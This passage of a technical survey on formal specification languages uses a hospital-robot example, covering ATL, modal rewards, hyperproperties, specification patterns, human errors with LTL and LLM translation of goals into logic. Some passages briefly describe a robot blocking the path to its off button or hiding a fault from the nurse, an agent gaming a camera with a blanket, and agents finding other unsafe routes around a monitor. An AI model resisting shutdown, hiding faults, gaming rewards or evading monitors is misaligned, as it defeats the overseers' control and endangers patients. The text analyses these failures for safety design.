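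What could happen also depends on other people's actions. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) replaces E with an operator that names a group of agents, as *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) explains. The formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F `at_charger` means that the robot has a strategy for reaching the charger whatever everyone else does. Suppose the robot is behind a locked door and only a nurse has the key. EF `at_charger` is true, because the nurse might open the door. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F `at_charger` is false, but ⟨⟨robot, nurse⟩⟩F `at_charger` is true, because together they can get the robot to the charger. The right formula depends on whether the staff are willing to let the robot rely on a nurse.

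The robot may also lack the information to use a strategy. If one of two identical doors leads to the charger and the other to a cupboard that locks behind the robot, a successful choice exists, but the robot doesn't know which door to choose. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) therefore requires a strategy to succeed on all paths that the agents consider possible. In one of its examples, two agents cannot ensure that they collide, because they do not know how. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) likewise defines strategies that depend only on an agent's own local state.

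### Rewards that depend on what is possible

Skalse and Abate introduce *modal reward functions* for such tasks. An ordinary reward depends on the state s and the action a. A modal reward R(s, a, τ) also depends on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, a modal reward could be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the robot cannot get back to its starting point.

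They prove that an ordinary reward can produce the same policy ranking in any one known environment. The proof fixes τ, which leaves a function of s and a. They also prove that no ordinary reward works in all environments unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that a single ordinary reward would always give the same ranking. The second result follows directly from the definition, so the difficulty lies in showing that a particular task is not vacuous. The example of the two hospitals shows that instruction 7 is not vacuous, because the staff's ranking changes with the door while the robot's steps stay the same.

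A learning agent could still estimate what is possible. Skalse and Abate propose describing an ability as a small learning task of its own, which they call an *affordance*. For the charger, the task gives a reward of 1 each time the robot enters it, with gamma close to 1. Let V(s′) be the highest expected total for this task from the next state s′. The robot's main reward could then be

R(s, a, s′) · tanh(V(s′)),

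where R is the reward for its ordinary work. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, so the robot earns nothing in places with no way back. The robot can learn V with Q-learning while it works, even if it rarely visits the charger. Skalse and Abate only outline this method and leave testing it to future work.

The formula is only an example, and it has two weaknesses. First, it can barely reduce the reward even when the robot will probably get trapped. Suppose gamma is 0.99 and a robot at the charger can leave and re-enter it every two steps. V is then about 50 right next to the charger. If the robot has only a 10% chance of getting in and is otherwise trapped, V is about 5, but tanh(5) is 0.9999, so the robot still earns almost the full reward. Second, the formula can encourage the robot to get trapped when R is negative. If R is −1 for every step until delivery, the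 robot can stop the penalties by driving into a trap, where they are multiplied by 0.

Skalse and Abate also explain why someone might want such goals. A robot trained in simulation may underestimate real dangers, so it could be safer to have it avoid not only dangerous states but also states from which it could quickly reach them. They add that work on avoiding side effects is naturally about what remains possible.

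### Does a `can_return` proposition solve the problem?

As mentioned earlier, a proposition `can_return` turns instruction 7 into G `can_return`, so one could object that LTL was only missing a word. In planning, this objection is strong. Since version 2.2, PDDL has had *derived predicates*, which the planner computes from other facts by a rule. If `has_charger` marks the charger's location, the modeller can write:

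```
(:derived (can_return ?p - place)
  (or (has_charger ?p)
      (exists (?q - place)
        (and (path ?p ?q) (can_return ?q)))))

(:constraints
  (always (forall (?p - place)
    (imply (robot_at ?p) (can_return ?p)))))
```

The planner applies the rule until it adds no new facts, which is the same backward search used to check EF `at_charger`. The `path` facts come from the problem file, so the rule works for any floor plan without anyone listing the safe places by hand.

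The rule is correct only if the robot's ability to return depends on nothing but the map. If the robot is two moves from its charger with enough battery for one, `can_return` is still true. The modeller can fix this by adding the remaining charge as a second argument. But if the robot has to push beds out of its way, whether it can return depends on where all the beds are, and 20 beds can occupy 200 rooms in more than 10²⁷ ways, even with at most one bed per room. This problem resembles Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete, whereas a planner can evaluate a fixed set of derived predicates in time polynomial in the number of objects. Unless all PSPACE problems can be solved in polynomial time, which few researchers expect, no fixed set of derived predicates can compute `can_return` for every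 puzzle of this kind.

For a learning agent without a map, the objection is weaker. The robot takes the same steps in both hospitals, so it needs a map or a learned model of the building to determine the value of `can_return`. The formula G `can_return` looks like ordinary LTL, but the value of `can_return` depends on the transition function, as a modal reward does.

### Switching the robot off

"It must always be possible to switch the robot off" is also an instruction about ability, in this case the staff's. An obvious LTL version is G(`pressed` → X `off`), which means the robot is off one step after anybody presses the button. If nurses sometimes press it, a cut wire violates this formula. But a robot that blocks the way to the button satisfies it, because nobody ever presses the button. As in the proof about the charger, removing behaviours keeps the formula true but destroys the ability.

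AG EF `off` is too weak. It is true if the robot could switch itself off, even if no nurse can make it do so. In ATL, the instruction becomes

AG ⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩F `off`,

which requires the nurse to have a strategy that works whatever the robot does. F allows any delay, so for an emergency stop the staff would replace it with X or another short deadline.

*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) points out that these operators can be nested to describe how one agent gives another an ability or takes it away. For example, ¬⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩F `off` means that the robot has no strategy that is certain to take away the nurse's ability to switch it off. This is weaker than the previous formula, because the nurse might still lose the ability by accident.

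Skalse and Abate mention a related instruction, never to enter a state in which the agent could not receive a feedback signal. They say their affordance-based rewards arguably do not cover this instruction, because it makes sense only when there is more than one agent. The ATL formula covers only what the nurse is able to do, so a robot can satisfy it even while hiding a fault so that the nurse sees no reason to press the button.

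### Keeping secret which patient is ill

Suppose two wards have one patient each, and one of the patients is seriously ill. Visitors can see where the robot goes, and the staff do not want its route to reveal which patient it is. A nurse who sees the robot go to ward A and then to ward B cannot tell whether the route reveals this, because that depends on where the robot would have gone if the other patient had been ill.

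*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *trace property* as a set of traces and a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a trace property if each of its traces belongs to the set, and a hyperproperty if its whole set of traces is one of the permitted sets. "The mean response time in each run is below one second" is a trace property, while "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

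Secrecy is not a trace property, and the proof again works by removing behaviours. Suppose the robot chooses the order of its visits at random. There are four possible runs, because either patient may be ill and either ward may come first, and the route doesn't reveal which patient is ill. If we remove the two runs in which the robot visits the healthy patient first, every trace property that the first system satisfied still holds, because each remaining run was possible before. But the route now reveals which patient is ill, because the robot always visits that patient first.

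*HyperLTL* extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, written ∀π ("for every trace π") and ∃π ("for some trace π"). Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, use it to formalise several kinds of secrecy. Let `ill_A` mean that the patient in ward A is the ill one, and write π ~ π′ if `at_A` and `at_B` have the same values in both traces at every step. Two of their definitions, adapted to the hospital, are:

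- *Observational determinism*: ∀π ∀π′. π ~ π′. All runs look the same to visitors.
- *Generalized noninterference*: ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G(`ill_A`[π] ↔ `ill_A`[π″]) ∧ π′ ~ π″. Every route that occurs at all can occur whichever patient is ill.

| Robot's behaviour | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Always ward A first | satisfied | satisfied |
| Random order | violated | satisfied |
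| Ill patient first | violated | violated |

Observational determinism is stricter than secrecy requires here, but it has the advantage that removing runs can never violate it.

CTL\* has path quantifiers, but it cannot compare two runs. In a formula of the form AAφ, the second A selects a new path, and φ applies only to that path, not to the first. HyperLTL can compare runs, but it cannot express "always able to return", because the two corridor buildings have exactly the same traces. Clarkson and colleagues define a larger logic, HyperCTL\*, that can express both. Alternatively, each state can record more information, such as which side of the one-way door the robot is on. Clarkson and Schneider note that sets of traces can preserve the branching structure if the states contain enough information.

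Rewards cannot express this kind of secrecy either, even with memory. Suppose each patient is equally likely to be the ill one, and consider four policies: always ward A first, always ward B first, ill patient first, and healthy patient first. Only the first two keep the secret. Let a₁ and a₂ be the total rewards for starting with ward A and ward B when the patient in ward A is ill, and b₁ and b₂ the corresponding totals when the patient in ward B is ill.

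| Policy | Expected total | Secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Always ward A first | (a₁ + b₁)/2 | kept |
| Always ward B first | (a₂ + b₂)/2 | kept |
| Ill patient first | (a₁ + b₂)/2 | revealed |
| Healthy patient first | (a₂ + b₁)/2 | revealed |

The two secret-keeping policies have the same combined value as the two revealing ones, so they cannot both score higher than both of the others. The newspapers-and-tea task has the same pattern, but there a reward machine could record the first offer and reward the robot for making the other one later. That doesn't work here because the two choices that need comparing never occur in the same run.

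HyperLTL can express whether a run is possible, but not how likely it is. If the robot visits the ill patient first 99% of the time, all four runs are still possible and generalized noninterference holds. But a visitor who sees it go to ward A first can be 99% sure who is ill. Clarkson and colleagues left policies that involve probabilities to future work.

A logic with an operator for knowledge can also express the instruction "the visitors never know which patient is ill". In this logic, visitors know something if it is true in every run that has looked the same to them so far. Clarkson and colleagues state a theorem that HyperLTL can express everything a common logic of this kind can. However, Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) cites a result that HyperLTL and epistemic temporal logic can each express something the other cannot.

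Checking these formulas can take a lot of computation. If all quantifiers are of the same kind, as in observational determinism, the memory required grows only logarithmically with the number of states in the system. In general, each switch between ∀ and ∃ can add another exponential to the memory required. Planning for a single run can be simpler. In *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025), a robot may enter a secret region only if an alternative path that leads somewhere else would look the same to an observer. The planner therefore computes two paths together, one for the robot to follow and one to serve as the alternative. *HypRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to hyperproperties.

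## From an instruction to a formula: what people and language models write

A goal language helps only if somebody writes the right formula in it. Researchers have collected the formulas that people write in practice, tested how well people read and write them, and tried having language models write them.

### Which intentions people write down

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers and student projects. The specifications concerned systems such as communication protocols, databases and avionics. Of these, 511 (92%) fitted a *pattern*, which is a template with gaps for propositions:

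| Pattern | Basic formula | Number | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | G(p → F q) | 245 | After every visit to ward A, go to the charger at some point |
| Universality | G p | 119 | The fridge is never warm |
| Absence | G ¬p | 85 | Never enter the isolation ward |
| Existence | F p | 26 | Deliver the medicine |
| Precedence | ¬q W p | 26 | No visit to ward A before ward B |
| Other patterns | various | 10 | At most two visits to ward A |
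| No pattern | | 44 | |

The three most common patterns make up about 80% of the sample. PDDL3 can express the basic forms of all three with `sometime-after` and `always`, which supports Gerevini and Long's view that many interesting goals don't need nested operators. But some of the matches are more complicated. For example, 41 responses also forbid some other event between p and q, which requires an "until".

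The 92% figure warrants some caution because Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications. The patterns also seem to have influenced what this group wrote. The share of the group's specifications that applied to only part of a run, such as the time between an alarm and its reset, rose from 5% before the patterns existed to 33% afterwards.

A more basic limitation is that the sample consists mostly of formal specifications, so it contains few intentions that people dropped because their formal language could not express them. All the patterns describe what must happen in every run, so none of them fits instruction 7, which is about what the robot could do.

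In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) started from English instead. They took 245 requirements for mobile robots from robotics papers and developed a catalogue that grew to 22 patterns. It covers four of the hospital instructions, with the patterns Visit (instruction 1), Global Avoidance (2), Patrolling (4) and Fair Visit (5). It has no patterns for priorities or abilities, as in instructions 6 and 7.

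The team then tried to express 436 other English requirements with the catalogue. Of these, 66 (15%) fitted no pattern, so the team added new ones. In a further test on 1,216 formulas from Spectra, a tool for programming robots, the original patterns matched only 424 (35%). The paper reports a final coverage of 92%, but this includes patterns that the team added after the first check.

The most common form in Spectra was G(p → X q), which accounted for 482 formulas (40%). In the older survey, only 8 specifications required a response in the next step. Spectra's restricted syntax probably explains much of this difference, because its safety rules can refer only to the current state and the next one.

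### One sentence, several formulas

Two members of Menghi's team independently read each of the 436 English requirements. Of these, 102 seemed ambiguous to at least one reader. Another 268 fitted the catalogue and seemed clear to both, but the readers chose the same patterns for only 112 of them, even though they were experts and had written the catalogue themselves. This may overstate their disagreement, because different patterns can sometimes produce equivalent formulas.

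Their example of an ambiguous requirement is "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", which may or may not prescribe an order. Suppose the staff do mean an order, such as "visit ward B and then ward A". An expert might write

F(`at_B` ∧ F `at_A`).

A robot that visits ward A, then ward B, then ward A again satisfies this formula, although it went to ward A first. Menghi and colleagues fix this by adding ∧ (¬`at_A` U `at_B`), which keeps the robot out of ward A until it has been to ward B.

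Their own catalogue contains a mistake of a similar kind. The Fair Visit pattern is meant to ensure that the numbers of visits to any two places differ by at most one. For two wards, its formula requires at least one visit to each, together with

G(`at_A` → X(¬`at_A` W `at_B`)) ∧ G(`at_B` → X(¬`at_B` W `at_A`)).

This forces the robot to alternate, so it rejects the order A, B, B, A, even though neither ward is ever more than one visit ahead. It also rejects a single visit to ward A that lasts two steps.

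With three places, the formula is too lenient as well. After each visit to A, the robot must visit B before it returns to A. The same rule applies to B and C, and to C and A. The order A, B, C, A, B, A obeys all three rules but visits A three times and C only once. Menghi and colleagues inspected their patterns by hand and tested them in simulated buildings, but the missions used only two locations for this pattern, so they could not reveal the problem.

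### How often people get temporal logic wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a robotics talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL and the audience did not notice. They first collected typical errors from 90 students, then tested three other groups. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. The questions used simple propositions, such as whether a red light is on, so most of the difficulty lay in the logic.

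A follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), tested more students and 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in both studies.

| Group | Logic | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | LTL | 23% | 47% |
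| 29 researchers who knew LTL, 2021 | LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | LTL | 24% | 47% |
| 31 students before their first LTL lecture, 2022 | LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course, after the lecture | LTL | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 | LTL and LTLf | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from the symposium, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 20% | 34% |

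The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The people from the symposium also had no refresher, whereas the students in the two rows above had just attended lectures on both logics. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

The most common writing mistake in the first study was leaving out a G. "Once the fire alarm has sounded, stay out of the corridor for good" is written G(`alarm` → G ¬`at_corridor`). Without the inner G, the formula bans the corridor only while the alarm is sounding. Without the outer G, it applies only if the alarm sounds in the first state.

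Many participants also confused U with its weaker version W. Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who explained their reasoning aloud, thought that φ U ψ could be true even if ψ never came true. Gerevini and Long confused the same two operators in their faulty formula for `at-most-once`.

Another common mistake was to add a G in front of "until". Suppose the robot starts on its charger with a low battery and must stay there until the battery is full. The correct formula is `at_charger` U `charged`, but a participant might write

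(G `at_charger`) U `charged`.

Suppose the robot charges at steps 0 and 1, has a full battery at step 2 and drives to ward B at step 3. The staff want this behavior, and the correct formula is true. The mistaken formula requires G `at_charger` to be true at step 0, so the robot must be on the charger at every step from then on. The robot leaves at step 3, which makes the mistaken formula false. Unless the battery is full at the start, a robot can satisfy that formula only by staying on the charger forever.

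The study gives a similar example, (G `red`) U ¬`red`, and calls it unsatisfiable, but the formula just means "the red light is off at the start". If the light is off at the start, ¬`red` holds immediately and the formula is true. If the light is on at the start, the formula requires it to stay on forever and also to go off, which is impossible.

Students sometimes also answered that LTL could not express a sentence at all. All seven such answers that the study reports were wrong.

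### Checking a finished formula

If writing is the hard part, a specialist or a program could write the formula and the staff could check it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on a similar task using signal temporal logic, which is related to LTL and includes clock times and measurements. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods.

Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plans that satisfied it would lose.

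On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a defeat. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

People more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but the study found no significant difference between raw formulas, an indented English version and a decision tree. Translating a formula back into English for the staff may therefore not be enough to reveal a mistake.

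Showing the staff concrete runs, as in the trace test, may work better. If a specialist is unsure which formula the staff mean by "visit ward B and then ward A", a program can search for a run that satisfies one candidate and violates the other, such as ward A, ward B, ward A. A nurse can say whether this run is acceptable without knowing any logic. None of these studies tested this procedure, but in the follow-up by Greenman and colleagues, the three groups that answered questions about LTLf misjudged whether a trace satisfied a formula in only 2% to 8% of cases.

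### Language models as translators

A language model's translation can fail because no planner can parse it, or because it is well-formed but means something different from the instruction. Planetarium, a benchmark from 2024, measured both problems by asking models to write PDDL problem files from English descriptions. 96.1% of GPT-4o's files were valid PDDL, but only 24.8% described the right problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, still reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were correct on one benchmark, and calls specification the bottleneck.

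More recent models do much better on a narrower task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a PDDL domain, a list of objects and a goal in English. The models had to write only the goal in PDDL, not the initial state. Employees of a company that uses planning to test video games wrote the 90 goals, more than half of which came from people with no experience of PDDL. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the given domain, and for those the correct answer was to say so.

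The models answered between 92% and 96% of the 90 cases correctly. A PDDL expert checked every goal that did not exactly match a reference answer. For inexpressible goals, an answer counted as correct if it identified the goal as inexpressible, and nobody checked the explanation.

Only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax. Based on the published percentages, the models made about 33 errors, and in 18 of these they wrote a PDDL goal for an instruction that could not be expressed. This kind of error is more dangerous because a planner will accept the goal. If the instruction is "deliver the medicine without entering the isolation ward" and the domain keeps no record of the route, a model could write `(item_at medicine ward_a)` and omit the ban without warning. An earlier prompt led to many more of these errors, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

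For temporal logic, a program can stop a language model from ever writing a badly formed formula. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) does this in two steps. One model replaces the phrases that stand for propositions with numbered placeholders, so that "the asset" and a later "it" get the same number. A second model then writes the formula, and at each step the program lets it choose only symbols that the grammar allows. On three benchmarks, the method improved accuracy over earlier methods by 5.49% on average, and by 14.06% on data from unfamiliar domains.

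A grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. The paper translates its example instruction, "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room", as F(`red_room` ∧ F `green_room`). If these propositions give the robot's position, a robot that visits both rooms without touching the box satisfies the formula.

Deciding whether a formula has the right meaning is difficult. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tests translation into ATL, a logic for describing what agents can achieve, and its extension ATL\*. Two experts wrote 1,100 pairs of sentences and formulas, and 218 of these pairs formed the test set. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 reproduced the expected formula exactly in 21% of cases. Its score rose to 69% when another language model, acting as a judge, also accepted formulas that were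 written differently but had the same meaning. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reached 86%. A much smaller model with 7 billion parameters reached 84% after training on 765 of the pairs.

These scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 judged its own output, its score fell from 86% to 63%, mainly because it rejected harmless name changes, such as `error_state` for `error`. Two human experts checked 599 translations, and their verdicts agreed most closely with those of Llama-3.3-70B, the judge that gave the higher scores.

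Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do so alone, or that the rovers can do so together. Aruta and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model gives both readings. The people who wrote the instruction still have to choose one.

### Words that must become propositions

A translator can treat `error` and `error_state` as interchangeable labels, but a robot needs a way to determine whether the proposition is true. This is easy for `at_A` but hard for words such as "harm" and "consent".

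Suppose the staff say, "Approach a patient's bed only with the patient's consent." The formula is short:

G(`at_bedside` → `consent`).

The operators are right, and all the difficulty is in `consent`. A sensor or a program could decide simpler propositions instead, but each of them gets some cases wrong:

| Substitute for `consent` | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| `signed_form` | The patient signed this morning but has since changed their mind. |
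| `said_yes` | The patient is confused, or thinks the robot is bringing lunch. |
| `no_objection` | The patient is asleep. |

"Harm" is even harder to capture. A proposition `collision` does not cover medicine that arrives too late, and the effects of the delay may appear only after the run has ended. An injection hurts, but the patient may be worse off without it, so judging harm often requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which no sensor can observe.

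Even a well-chosen proposition needs a reliable detector, and temporal operators can magnify the detector's errors. Suppose a camera wrongly reports `harm` in one of every 1,000 harmless steps, with errors independent across steps. Over a shift of 1,000 harmless steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After a single false report, the program that checks G ¬`harm` treats the rule as permanently broken.

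F has the opposite weakness. If a sensor wrongly reports `med_A` just as often, the program counts F `med_A` as satisfied in 63% of shifts in which the robot delivers nothing. Requiring three reports in a row, with F(`med_A` ∧ X `med_A` ∧ XX `med_A`), reduces this to about one shift in a million. But it doesn't help with systematic errors, because a camera that mistakes a folded blanket for the medicine will probably do so at every step. A learning agent can even learn to put a blanket in front of the camera, since this earns the same reward as a real delivery and may be easier.

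Software can sometimes improve the definition of a proposition. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal. The region contains a trap the agent cannot escape. The paper's program, AutoSpec, examines the agent's failed runs and redefines the region to exclude the trap. It can also add intermediate goals or alternative routes.

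AutoSpec guarantees that every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so if the staff's definition of `consent` is too strict, AutoSpec can never relax it. If the definition is too loose, AutoSpec may leave it unchanged, because it makes changes only when the agent has trouble learning the task, not when a patient would object to the result.

### Formulas or written principles

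The alternative is to give an agent principles in ordinary language, such as "do not harm patients", and let it work out how to apply them. Language models have made this practical. In Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the revised answers.

The main advantage of written principles is that they can cover cases nobody has listed. An agent that understands "only with the patient's consent" may recognise that a sleeping patient has not consented, even if no one has defined a proposition for that case. Staff can also write and discuss principles without learning LTL.

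Formulas are better than written principles when somebody needs a guarantee. A planner can prove that a plan satisfies a formula, if its model of the building is correct, and a monitor always returns the same verdict for the same trace. Written principles allow no such proof, and the agent that must obey them also interprets them. The disagreements within Menghi's team suggest that interpretations can differ even for simple sentences about where a robot should go, and a word like "harm" leaves far more room for disagreement.

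Staff can combine the two approaches. The ban on the isolation ward has a clear meaning and a sensor can reliably detect violations, so they can write it as a formula and have a planner or monitor enforce it. "Be considerate towards patients" can remain a written principle. For consent, a language model could process the conversation and set `consent` to true or false, while a formula determines what the robot may do next. Any guarantee then depends on the language model setting `consent` correctly.

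A monitor can block a language-model agent's unsafe actions without making the agent useful. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the review's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, and each rests on only one or two studies.

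A hospital robot could fail in the same way if a monitor stopped it at the door of the isolation ward and it then looked for another way in. A planner avoids this by finding a complete plan that obeys the ban on entering the ward before the robot sets off. Dantas and colleagues list the enforcement of safety over whole plans among the most important open problems for language-model agents.
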